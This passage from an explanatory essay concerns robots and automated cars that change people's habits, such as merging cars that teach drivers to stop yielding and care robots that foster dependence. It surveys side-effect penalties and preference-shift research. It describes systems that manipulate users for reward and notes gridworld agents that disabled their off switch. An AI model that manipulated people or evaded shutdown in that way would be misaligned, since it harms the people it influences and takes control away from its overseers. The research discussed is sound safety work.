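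At the commuter's junction, "without the system" could mean an empty lane, a human driver who merges there every morning, or an automated car with different software. If she would have learned to close the gap on anyone who cut in daily, the car caused the shift compared with an empty lane, but not compared with a human driver. A regulator deciding whether to allow the fleet on that road needs the comparison with human drivers.

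### Means and by-products

Carroll and colleagues use causal diagrams in which a system has an incentive to change people if its actions can affect its reward by changing them. Having this incentive doesn't show that a robot acts on it. For example, a car gets more reward if drivers become more docile, but its planner can't choose actions to cause that change if it uses a static human model, in which drivers never change.

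A more informative test is to change the robot's model of people and see whether its behavior changes. In the invented example of thirty mornings, each merge made the commuter less likely to yield, and the best of the four policies was to merge one morning and wait the next. If the car's model instead treats her habits as fixed, the car merges every morning. It was therefore waiting to keep her willing to yield, as a means to a higher score.

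Looking for an intention inside the robot works less well than testing its behaviour. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition by Ashton under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A car that plans with a dynamic human model meets all four conditions. The machine in the cursor game steered people towards its own ideal point, but it had no model of them and so could not foresee this result. It would have settled on a different rule if people had responded differently, so a behavioural test would detect the steering even though Ashton's definition does not count it as intended.

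The same test should apply to the company. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning of recommender systems can favour strategies that manipulate people over the long term, even if the system itself optimises only short-term measures. Choosing merging software by how much time it saves could have the same effect, even if no car in the fleet plans more than a few seconds ahead.

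A side effect is a change that is neither the goal of the robot's task nor a means to it. If the robot relies on a habit shift to raise its score, it is exploiting the shift, which is then not strictly a side effect. An exploited shift may be worse, because it will tend to grow as the robot improves, whereas a side effect may shrink or grow. The exploited shift tends to grow because the robot gets better at its task partly by getting better at changing people.

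Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Personalisation* that when a robot adapts to individual users and its designers optimise it for engagement or acceptance, manipulation can count as an improvement under the robot's own measures of success. A rule that covered only side effects would not cover the resulting changes in users.

Exploitation in this sense isn't always wrong. For example, software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is meant to change what the pupil believes.

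### Approval before and after

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to affect them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Neither answer is enough alone, because a person may not know in advance what the change will be like, and the robot may later have altered the standards by which she judges it. If she objected at first and approves later, the harm to her and the difficulty of reversing the change should carry more weight than either answer.

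If a habit shift harms other people, the commuter's approval isn't enough to decide whether it is a side effect. She may be delighted that she has learned to shut out cars, but the driver behind her has to brake whenever she does it.

She also has to know what she is approving. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. In a merge, the commuter can see that the car is trying to enter the gap. She probably doesn't know that it is also planning for how she will drive next week.

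However, disclosure doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that guilt trips can manipulate people without being hidden. Carroll and colleagues instead classify influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if they don't. The car that honked and then blocked the way on the one-lane bridge acted openly, but it left drivers with only one choice that benefited them, which is close to the usual definition of coercion.

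A speeding fine works the same way, and most people accept fines because a public authority sets them and drivers can appeal. The retaliating car had no public authority behind it and offered no appeal. Andriella and colleagues would accept influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal. That standard is sensible for a robot in someone's home but too narrow for the road, because a driver who bullies others shouldn't be able to veto every measure that protects those people.

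### Which changes should count

On the strictest view, every lasting change the robot causes is a side effect unless it is part of the task. The best argument for this view is that the company that profits from a change will often decide whether it is harmful. Harm may also build up too slowly for anyone to notice at first. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of people who stay on a platform longer than they want to. In one evening, they may lose only the time they needed to do laundry, but over a lifetime they can lose years to scrolling.

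The usual objection is that all agents shape each other. A human driver who merges every morning also teaches the commuter something, and Carroll and colleagues note that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them. Sagheb and colleagues warn that even a car that always yields may make drivers more aggressive. A robot will therefore teach some habits however it is designed, and the designer can only choose which ones.

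A narrower view counts only changes that are harmful or that people would reject if they understood them. This leaves robots free to teach and matches what most people care about. But someone has to define harm, and Carroll and colleagues expect that to be politically fraught outside simple settings. If the commuter yields more readily than she used to, the company may call her a safer driver, while she may feel that the car pressured her into it.

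Others would hold people responsible for their own adaptation. The commuter is a licensed adult who knows that she shouldn't accelerate to shut another vehicle out, and nobody made her do it. People on the one-lane bridge could explain why they took the submissive car's right of way, and treating them as products of the car's behaviour would ignore their reasons.

This argument is strongest when people know what they are doing and could easily do otherwise. It is weak when they haven't noticed the change, have dementia or are children. It also doesn't apply to a cyclist hit by a newly aggressive driver, since the cyclist didn't adapt to anything. And one party's blame need not reduce another's. The commuter can be at fault for a dangerous manoeuvre, and the company for software that rewarded it every morning.

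Each view is useful for a different purpose. A designer should record every lasting by-product as a side effect before judging it, because the harm may appear only later. Whether a side effect needs a remedy should depend on whether it does harm and whether the person gave informed approval. A person's own choices affect how much of the blame is hers, but the robot still caused the shift.

### When each car adds almost nothing

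Suppose 200 automated cars each merge in front of the commuter once a year, and each merge lowers her chance of yielding by 0.2 percentage points. By the end of the year, her chance of yielding has fallen from 90 to 50 per cent. If one of the cars had not merged, it would have fallen to 50.2 per cent. The cars together have changed how she drives, even though no single car made a noticeable difference.

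If the cars run the same software, we should judge the fleet as one robot. This is harder when the cars belong to separate companies. If four companies own 50 cars each, removing one company's cars would leave her at 60 per cent, so each company accounts for 10 of the 40 points.

But habits may not build up so evenly. Suppose instead that she yields for the first 100 merges and then stops altogether. If any one company's cars had been absent, she would still have been through 150 merges and stopped. Each company could then truthfully claim that its cars made no difference. It is better to ask whether a company's cars were part of a group large enough to cause the change. To find out, a regulator would have to measure drivers' habits across all the fleets, because no company's own data would show the total.

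### Who answers for the change

A robot can be causally responsible for a habit shift, just as ice can be for a crash, but blaming either would achieve nothing. Moral and legal responsibility falls on the people and organisations that design, operate and use the robot, and it is difficult to decide which of them is responsible.

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes no one can justly be blamed. To be responsible, a person has to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between actions. This works well for ordinary products. If someone burns down his house with a candle that burned normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may be beyond the control of both the manufacturer and the user. In one of his examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, then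 runs into a child and injures him. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents could have predicted that it would gallop.

The responsibility gap is narrower for habit shifts than for accidents like this. Matthias gives little weight to statistics, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum doesn't prevent a particular lift from making a mistake. But when a fleet changes people's habits, the statistic measures the harm itself. If a third of drivers on a road stop yielding, the company can measure that and change its software, even if it can't predict what any one driver will do. It also knows from published experiments that people take advantage of a car that always yields.

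A responsibility gap remains the first time a robot finds a tactic nobody expected. The gap should close once the tactic appears in the logs, and an operator shouldn't escape responsibility by keeping no logs. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. Carroll and colleagues also expect systems to behave more and more unpredictably, but they say designers remain responsible for making them safe.

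Legal responsibility may not follow moral responsibility. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests looking for an AI system's intent in the aims of its designers, the purpose of the product, the intention of the user, or the effects that someone could have foreseen, which is close to a negligence standard. According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulating a financial market has to be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. If lawmakers took the American approach to drivers' habits, a company whose cars accidentally made people more aggressive would escape liability, though it might not under the British approach.

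A designer chooses what the robot's score rewards and how the robot models people. An operator decides how many robots to use, where to use them and when to update them. People who deal with the robot are responsible for what they knowingly do. Andriella and colleagues note that responsibility is harder to divide when one robot contains AI systems from several manufacturers. In their example of a robot that gives cognitive training to older people, the developers, clinicians and caregivers agree explicitly on their responsibilities and keep logs of the interactions. Making these arrangements is much easier before anything has gone wrong.

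### The merging car

The commuter's junction can produce at least four different habit shifts:

| Shift | Means or by-product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She yields more readily to a car that plans for her future behaviour | Means | Exploitation |
| She closes the gap on a car whose model assumes that she never changes | By-product, and costly for the car | Side effect |
| She pushes in front of a car that always gives way | By-product | Side effect |
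| She closes the gap on human drivers as well | By-product | Side effect, if it happens |

Her habit of yielding may be good or bad for her. If she used to race for the gap, yielding may make the junction safer. If she was already driving carefully, the car is only delaying her. Before the fleet arrives, the company could ask a sample of local drivers whether they would accept cars that are hard to predict if this stopped people from blocking the cars. It could explain the method and ask them again a year later.

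After the experiments on the bridge and in the driving simulator, a company can no longer call the second and third shifts unforeseeable. No one has measured the fourth shift on real roads, but the warning from Sagheb and colleagues is enough to oblige an operator to look for it. The company can change its software overnight, but drivers will keep their old expectations for a while, as with Waymo's more assertive cars.

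The company should be accountable for the first three shifts as patterns across many drivers, and for the fourth if its cars turn out to cause it. A driver who accelerates dangerously into a gap is still at fault.

### The robot that teaches a better way to carry a table

When people followed HERB and turned the table clockwise, the robot's plan had worked, so their switching was a means to the robot's goal and not a side effect. People shared that goal, and they lost nothing by switching.

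It would have been more useful to ask participants beforehand whether they wanted the robot to push back if it had a better way to turn the table. Most people would probably agree to that and approve of the result once they learned that the robot's sensor had to face the door. Asking whether they wanted to turn the table clockwise would have been pointless, since the researchers had selected people who preferred the other way.

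They would have less reason to approve in the two-bottle experiment, where neither bottle was really better. The robot used much the same method in both cases, but the table case was the only one where it had a reason it could have given people.

Turning the table clockwise is better only because of the robot's sensor. If someone keeps doing it with a human partner, the habit has carried over but brings no benefit and little harm.

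The robot's real side effect came from giving way, which seemed to teach some people not to move aside in the hallway. This didn't improve the robot's score at the table, and it hardly matters in an online game. But if the robot will work in a hospital corridor, the designer should find out whether staff who have worked with it stop making room for it or for each other. If they do, an easy remedy is to have the robot tell them when it can't move aside.

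### The owner who will not sleep without the robot

Andriella and colleagues cite the case of an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robot seal, to illustrate how long-term assistance can erode a person's autonomy. Their source is James Wright, who spent 18 months doing fieldwork on care robots in Japan. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) recounts the description in Wright's book of a resident named Ito, possibly the same person, who had dementia and was fond of animals. She wanted to eat with Paro, took it to her room to be alone, and spoke to people less often. Some staff thought Paro was good for her, while others worried that it was worsening her dementia by encouraging her to withdraw.

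The staff couldn't tell from this whether Paro was the cause. Dementia can make people withdraw even without a robot, and Hundt suggests that Ito may have been escaping noise, bright light or other people's disapproval. To judge whether Paro caused the refusal to sleep, the home would need to know how the resident slept before Paro arrived, and whether a soft toy or a cat would have had the same effect.

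Such dependence can be a side effect or a means to the makers' goal, depending on what they built the robot to achieve. If they built it to calm people at bedtime, being unable to sleep without it is a side effect. If they tune it to maximise hours of use, dependence helps them meet that target, and the same inability to sleep is evidence of exploitation. An inspector should therefore ask the manufacturer what it measures.

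Makers can foresee that some users will become attached, but not which ones. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 who had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Four of them wanted to keep the robot afterwards, although standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. Wanting to keep a robot is a much weaker attachment than being unable to sleep without it. In Baisch and Kolling (2026), *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, longer use seemed to go with lower acceptance, especially among lonely people. Lonely people, whom makers most hope to help, may therefore be among the first to tire of the robot.

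The dependence mostly harms the resident when the robot is missing, whether because it has broken down, another resident has it, or the home has stopped paying for it. A resident who sleeps well with Paro every night may be better off than before. Many people sleep badly without their spouse or dog, and few would call that a side effect that needs a remedy. A robot is different because a company can withdraw it or stop repairing it for commercial reasons.

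If the resident has dementia, she may no longer be able to give informed approval. The staff can still ask what she used to want, talk to her family, and watch how she behaves with and without the robot. They should be careful about overruling her. Hundt argues that taking Paro away and pressing a resident to socialise could, in some cases, deny her autonomy and remove a real source of relief. The staff's "distaste and unease" are not evidence that she is worse off.

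Reversing the shift may also cause more harm than leaving it alone. In *Living with a robot at home*, Hung, Case and colleagues (2026) studied robots that let relatives make video calls and move around Canadian care homes. When the robots were removed, some people lost relationships and routines that mattered to them, while others felt little distress. The attachment was partly to the relatives on the screen, since these weren't companion robots.

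If a resident already can't sleep without Paro, giving her a second one is a better remedy than taking hers away. If she is well enough to want her independence back, the staff could help her spend gradually longer periods without it. The care home is responsible for introducing the robot, and the manufacturer for any feature designed to increase attachment. Andriella and colleagues argue that designers should plan for a robot's withdrawal as part of its life cycle. A care home should likewise decide who will pay for a replacement before a resident's first night with Paro.

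## Building a limit on habit shifts into the robot's objective

Designers can build some limits into a robot's software by lowering its score when it changes people's habits. They first have to decide which changes to penalize, because a robot shouldn't lose points for teaching someone a useful skill.

Most research on such penalties has dealt with objects, such as a vase that a robot might knock over on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot this score at every step:

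task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The deviation measures how far the world is from the baseline, and the designer chooses the weight β. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it gains too little from a shortcut to justify breaking a vase.

To apply the formula to habits, the designer has to include them in the state. If the state contains only positions and speeds, a driver who has stopped letting cars in looks the same as before once the vehicles have separated, and the robot receives no penalty. The robot can't measure a habit directly, so the penalty will depend on an estimate of how much the habit has changed.

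### Thirty forced merges

In a new invented example, a driver starts by letting cars merge with probability 0.80. Other traffic lowers this by 0.005 each morning. Her morning encounter with the robot car lowers it by a further 0.02 if the car forces its way in, or 0.01 if the car waits, because she learns that the robot will give way.

After thirty forced merges, her probability of yielding is 0.80 − 30 × 0.025 = 0.05. If the car had waited every time, it would be 0.35, and without the car it would be 0.65. The size of the shift depends on which of these the designer uses as the baseline:

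| Baseline | Shift after 30 forced merges | Shift after 30 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting point (0.80) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| A world without the robot (0.65) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A robot that always waits (0.35) | 0.30 | 0 |

If the baseline is her starting point, the car is also penalized for the 0.15 change that other traffic caused. If the baseline is a waiting robot, a car that always waits receives no penalty, but it has lowered her willingness to yield from 0.65 to 0.35, so waiting is not neutral. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, likewise note that a robot's mere presence can affect its surroundings, so a robot that does nothing differs from no robot.

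A larger penalty doesn't necessarily change what the car does. In every row of the table, forcing its way in causes a shift 0.30 larger than waiting does. Suppose the car scores 1 point more each morning by forcing its way in than by waiting, or 30 points in all, and its objective subtracts β times the final shift. Whichever baseline the designer chose, the car will then force its way in every morning if β is below 100 and wait every morning if β is above 100.

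The baseline does affect the car's choices if the penalty grows faster than the shift. Such a penalty makes sense if large shifts do disproportionate harm. If the penalty is 125 times the square of the shift, the car does best by forcing its way in on all thirty mornings with the waiting baseline, ten with the no-robot baseline and none with the starting baseline.

### Sushi, vases and habits

Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulations on a grid of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. The robot only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three deviation measures led the robot to take the sushi off the belt, which they call interference, because nobody can restore sushi once someone has eaten it.

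With habits, interference means preventing changes that would have happened without the robot. The merging car could reduce its penalty by making the driver slightly more willing to yield each morning, offsetting the effect of other traffic. Although that may sound welcome, the same penalty would give the car a reason to keep a nervous new driver from gaining confidence. A no-robot baseline removes this incentive because it already includes the confidence she would have gained without the car.

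However, that baseline can create a different problem, called offsetting. In another gridworld, a vase on a belt is moving towards the end, where it will fall and break. The robot earns its reward by taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so leaving it intact counts as a deviation from the baseline. With several of the measures, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

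For habits, offsetting means undoing a change. Suppose a robot is rewarded when an autistic child passes a test of following another person's gaze, and is then penalized for as long as the child differs from a child who never met the robot. After the test, the robot could reduce its penalty by making the child lose the skill.

Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase, so it should close the door behind it. Similarly, a car that had to force its way in during roadworks should afterwards try to restore drivers' willingness to yield.

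They suggest using a causal diagram to separate the consequences of the robot's completed task, which it would have to leave alone, from other changes, which it could repair. In the gaze example, the robot could help the child depend less on it but could not undo the skill the child gained. This works best when a task has a clear goal. It is harder to apply to a car that earns a little reward every morning, and Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as unsolved.

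### Charging for each action once

A stepwise baseline compares the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The robot is penalized once for each action, when it acts, so it can't reduce its penalty later by undoing the result. If "doing nothing" means waiting, the car in the example is penalized for a shift of 0.01 at each forced merge, and for a total of 0.30 over thirty merges.

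But this comparison misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one after the robot acts and one after it does nothing. For habits, this requires a forecast of how the person will change, which the dynamic human models can supply.

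Even with a perfect forecast, the penalty depends on what the robot does in the rest of the simulation. Suppose a driver yields with probability 0.80 until a car has forced its way in ten times, and with probability 0.20 from then on. If the simulated robot does nothing after its current action, the first nine merges appear harmless and the tenth receives the whole penalty. Lindner and colleagues object that this kind of simulation is like judging a jump without letting the robot plan its landing. They suggest that the simulated robot could follow its actual policy instead.

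That would help, but it would still undercount the change. If the car forces its way in on all thirty mornings, the driver's habit is changed for the last twenty. Leaving out any one of the first ten merges would delay the change by one morning, so each of them is charged for one morning. Leaving out a later merge would make no difference, so the later merges add no charge. The charges therefore cover ten mornings of changed behaviour instead of the actual twenty.

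For habits, it is better to simulate the whole month both with and without the robot. A designer could compare the results to choose between versions of the software before release, and check the chosen version for offsetting.

The "do nothing" baseline also has to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if it stopped acting. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. For a merging car, the baseline action should be something like staying in lane at a safe speed.

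### Measuring and weighting the deviation

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as any change is irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Under this measure, a fleet that had permanently changed one driver's habits would incur no further penalty for changing another's. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many situations have become harder to reach. A fleet operator could more simply add up the habit shifts across all drivers.

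The designer also has to decide whether to penalise change in only one direction. If the penalty applies only when drivers become less willing to yield, the car can intimidate them into always yielding without being penalised. Penalising any change discourages this, but it also penalises the car for making an aggressive driver more considerate.

The weight β is hard to set. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure, hidden from the robot, of what the designers wanted. Nobody has such a measure for real drivers. Lindner and colleagues add that the range of useful weights may be very narrow, so lowering β step by step may turn a robot that does nothing directly into one that does harm, much as the merging car switched from always waiting to always forcing at 100.

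### Counting what happens to other people

Four other proposals change the objective in different ways. The work behind them used simulations or invented examples, not robots with real people. The BAIT controller that Mun and colleagues tried with 30 drivers in 2026 comes closer, since its score includes the driver's trust. But it steers the driver's beliefs towards a target and doesn't penalize the car for moving them away from a baseline.

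*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) multiplies other people's expected future rewards by a "caring coefficient" and adds them to the robot's own. In one of the paper's gridworlds, two agents need the same key to make a box. With a coefficient of 0, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by 1 point and raise the other's by 90, so it returns the key once the coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first.

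Another version preserves other agents' options, meaning what they are able to do. A further version penalizes the robot for making others worse off but doesn't reward it for making them better off, so it is closer to a side-effect penalty.

To use this method for merging, a designer would have to measure delays, near misses and stress for everyone affected, and put them on a common scale. If the car's objective counted only the driver, and she got to work sooner by not letting others merge, the car would treat her new habit as a benefit. Giving one person a lot of weight can also burden another. In one example, an agent with a coefficient of 10 for a garden's owner builds a fence around the garden, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

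The method doesn't yet cover habits, because the other agents follow fixed policies. The first agent can take away their key but can't make them less willing to share one. A designer would need to model how people change and account for how their new habits affect everyone they meet.

### Penalising a change in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study how to penalise such changes directly. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model predicts how users' preferences would change under a new recommender system before it is released.

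The recommender then gets three scores for the items users choose, based on their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The third score is an attempt to approximate natural change. A recommender that makes people like whatever is easiest to supply does well on the first score but badly on the others.

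These were the results for simulated users when the recommender planned far ahead:

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but it reduced the first score by 30 per cent, which is more than the "slightly lower engagement" that the paper describes. The forecasts were also less accurate for the unpenalised recommender, where accuracy mattered most. When the researchers trained that recommender on the learned user model, the estimated sum of its three scores was 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true figure 15.52. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a company relying on them would have underestimated the harm of the unpenalised one.

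For the merging car, the equivalent data would be records of how drivers respond to several versions of the software. The designer would also have to assume how a driver's attitude leads to her actions, because nobody can observe the attitude. The "natural" baseline works poorly here, because a car that merges at random is neither safe nor natural. Junctions without automated cars would make a better comparison. The penalty can also discourage good changes, because it applies to any shift that the designer hasn't listed as safe.

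### Giving no credit for effects through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the robot's reason to cause change, rather than penalising the change. The designer marks part of the state as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what that part should be and that manipulating it can easily do harm. The robot then gets credit only for effects that don't pass through that part.

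In the paper's example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The short path earns 10 points and the long one earns 1. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the robot calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

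A merging car with this objective would have no reason to intimidate drivers or keep them guessing, but also no reason to protect their habits. In the first section's example of thirty mornings, the best policy was to merge on alternate mornings, which kept the commuter's probability of yielding at 0.85 or above. A car that isn't rewarded for its effect on her would merge whenever she was more likely than not to yield, which would lower its score and leave her yielding only about half the time. Removing the incentive to influence her would therefore make the side effect on her habit worse.

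Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that a robot with no motive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. In their simulation of a recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The experiments on yielding suggest that drivers' habits aren't stable in this sense either.

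The designer also has to know how the person's habit would have developed without the robot's influence. Beyond a single step, the designer can't determine the effects the method needs from experiments alone and has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

A designer may want both this approach, which deals with exploitation, and a penalty on habit shifts, which deals mainly with by-products. They are awkward to combine because the penalty gives the car a reason to manage the driver's habits, and Farquhar and colleagues want to remove that kind of motive.

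### When the person's standards change too

All these methods need some standard for judging the result, and the robot may change that standard too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the MDP so that a person's way of scoring outcomes can change with experience. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, so he scores each later one at +100. If a system adds up his scores at each moment, the total is positive from the third theory onwards.

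Using his original preferences would prevent this, but would also stop him from changing his mind. If he started out as a believer, the system would work to keep him one. Using his final preferences gives the system even more freedom to manipulate him. Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives but leaves others, such as the incentive to show clickbait that people later regret clicking on.

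The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most protective one allows a system to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Under this objective, if a care-home resident who values her independence would rather never meet Paro than become unable to sleep without it, the home couldn't introduce the robot, however much comfort it later brought her.

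To apply this rule, a designer would need to know how each possible version of a person would judge each outcome, including versions the person never becomes. Carroll and colleagues assume the designer knows all this and still find no satisfactory objective, so better measurement alone won't solve the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without such a theory. That is a reason to let people review a robot's effects instead of leaving everything to its objective.

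### After the robot is released

Some side effects appear only once a robot is in use. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Driving habits also differ between places, so an operator should monitor each new city separately.

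Before the cars arrive, the operator should record how often drivers let others merge, and then keep measuring this at junctions with and without the cars. Complaints are a poor substitute because drivers who have learned to take advantage of the cars have little reason to complain. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that feedback can be biased or late.

In the example of thirty forced merges, the shift compared with a world without the robot reaches 0.10 after five encounters if the car forces its way in, or ten if it waits. If researchers checked after a month of twenty working days, they would find that the forcing car had already caused a shift of 0.40. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 65 and 55 per cent, they would need about 370 drivers at each kind of junction, counting each driver once.

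The company should choose the limit before release and state the baseline with it. A limit of 0.40 after thirty encounters would allow the waiting car but not the forcing car if the baseline is a world without the robot. It would allow both if the baseline is a waiting robot, and neither if the baseline is the driver's starting point.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, use two limits: how much of a side effect people will tolerate, and how much worse the robot may do its own task to reduce that side effect. In their driving simulation, relaxing the second limit reduced side effects most. A company that refuses to let its cars arrive any later may therefore have few ways to protect drivers' habits.

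An operator can ask people which side effects they would tolerate. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about side effects that weren't dangerous, and analysed 180 responses about automated cars. About 88 per cent would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57 per cent would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. The respondents were judging descriptions and imagining themselves as passengers, who benefit from the car. For merging, the operator needs to ask the drivers who have to make room for the car.

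Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the robot to ask its designer for feedback instead of just lowering the robot's score. This suits habit shifts well, because the designer doesn't have to decide exactly how to weigh a driver's habits against a few seconds of the car's time.

**Roll back.** Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish side effects serious enough to suspend a service from milder ones the operator can correct while the service keeps running. A shift that causes collisions belongs in the first group. The operator must also be able to stop the robot whatever its objective. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, some agents penalized only for reducing what they could reach or achieve disabled their off switch to get to their goal.

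Going back to the old software doesn't restore people's habits. If the company in the example switches its cars from forcing back to waiting, the driver's willingness to yield will still fall each morning, by 0.015 instead of 0.025. Even if the company withdraws the cars, her willingness won't necessarily recover. The company should therefore test in advance whether any version of the software makes drivers more willing to yield again, tell drivers when the cars' behaviour changes, and keep measuring until the shift is back within the limit.

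If no version works, changing the road may be easier. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose altering a robot's surroundings when its software is hard to correct, for example by putting a protective sheet over a rug the robot would otherwise dirty. At the commuter's junction, a longer merging lane would give the car more chances to find a gap without anyone having to brake.
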